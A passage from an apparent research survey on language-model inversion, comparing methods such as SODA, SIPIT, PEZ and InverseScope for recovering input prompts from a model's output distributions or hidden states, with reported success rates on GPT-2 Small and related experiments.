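| 3 | 100% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 92.2% | 42.4% |
| 7 | 86.7% | 32.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

The failures seem to come from the search rather than from ambiguity in the target. Every input SODA found that reproduced the full logits was the original one. Searches for an input of the wrong length, between one and five tokens, never found a match.

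Much less than the full distribution can be enough to rule out wrong prompts. For prompts of up to three tokens, matching only the top two logits never led to a wrong one. When SODA was given only the identity of the top-ranked token, 98 percent of the prompts it found were wrong, because many prompts have the same most probable next token.

This explains an apparent disagreement with Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, who expect the recovered prompt not to be unique. Their target is output text, not a distribution. They represent each prompt token as probabilities over the vocabulary and adjust these by gradient descent until the model produces the target text. They argue for judging a recovered prompt by whether it produces that text, since a different prompt can be equally correct.

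SODA also uses weights over the vocabulary, so each trial embedding is a weighted average of real ones. Without SODA's other features, this gave no advantage. The weighted version recovered 23.4 percent of inputs, compared with 24.6 percent for descent on free embeddings followed by a switch to the nearest tokens. Most of the gain came from repeatedly shrinking the weights' scores towards zero, resetting the optimizer and leaving out a standard correction in Adam.

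The 24.6 percent rate is about what a search would get if it solved all the inputs of one or two tokens and half of those with three. That would fit the idea from the counting argument that only very short inputs leave free embeddings little room to move, but this distribution of successes is a guess.

#### From hidden states to a prompt

Input tokens are much easier to recover when the target contains the activation vector at every position. In a model that reads from left to right, the first vector depends only on the first token, the second on the first two, and so on. SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this to recover one token at a time. It tries candidate tokens, in an order guided by gradients, until one reproduces the given vector, and then moves to the next position. On 100 20-token prompts, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking an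 average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates without gradients took over an hour.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* also targets GPT-2 Small's last-layer vectors, but it optimizes the embedding without restricting it to real tokens and chooses a token only at the end. It recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5 percent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The larger candidate list holds a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so some of the improvement comes from checking many more tokens rather than from better descent.

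Gradient descent was still the main reason the algorithm found the right tokens. Even when the algorithm chose the wrong token, the right one was usually among the nearest to the fitted embedding. Counting equations predicts this, because each search fits one embedding of 768 numbers to a target of 768 numbers. Most errors involved common words and punctuation, whose embeddings are crowded together.

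The paper also gives a way to detect failure without knowing the original text. After choosing each token, the algorithm runs it through the model and compares the result with the target vector. The total squared error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts, but was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect ones by the end of the prompt. In some failures, the free embedding fit its target well but was nearest to the wrong token. The paper describes this as a sign of flat regions in the loss.

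### Snapping a fitted vector to the nearest token

Fitting free embeddings first and rounding them to real tokens afterwards works only if gradient descent finds embeddings close to those of real tokens. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) fitted 20 free embeddings to activations that a steering vector had produced. With these embeddings, two models answered in German on 93 and 97 percent of prompts. When Akar replaced each embedding with its nearest token, neither model answered any prompt in German.

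In the GPT-2 experiments, a real token had produced each target vector, so that token's embedding was an exact solution, and the algorithm tested several candidates before choosing. Akar's target, by contrast, came from adding a vector inside the network, and there may be no list of tokens that reproduces it exactly. Rounding also changed all 20 embeddings at once, and no search followed to correct the resulting errors.

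Rounding more often doesn't necessarily help. Skapars and colleagues tested PEZ, a method that computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens and uses it to update the free embeddings. It recovered 14.1 percent of the inputs when the target was a next-token distribution, fewer than rounding once at the end did. SIPIT also checks real tokens throughout and recovered every input, but it had a separate target vector for each token. A single distribution is matched exactly only when all the tokens are right.

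We may be able to understand a fitted vector without finding a single text that matches it. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) trains a generator to produce many inputs whose activations are close to a target activation. What those inputs have in common suggests what the activation represents. For an activation from "John is a doctor", they might include "Mary is a doctor" but not "John hates apples", which would suggest that the vector encodes the occupation and not the name. The same procedure could be tried on a vector fitted to a distribution, as long as we check how close the generated inputs' activations are to it, because the generator will return text even if no text has an activation near the vector.
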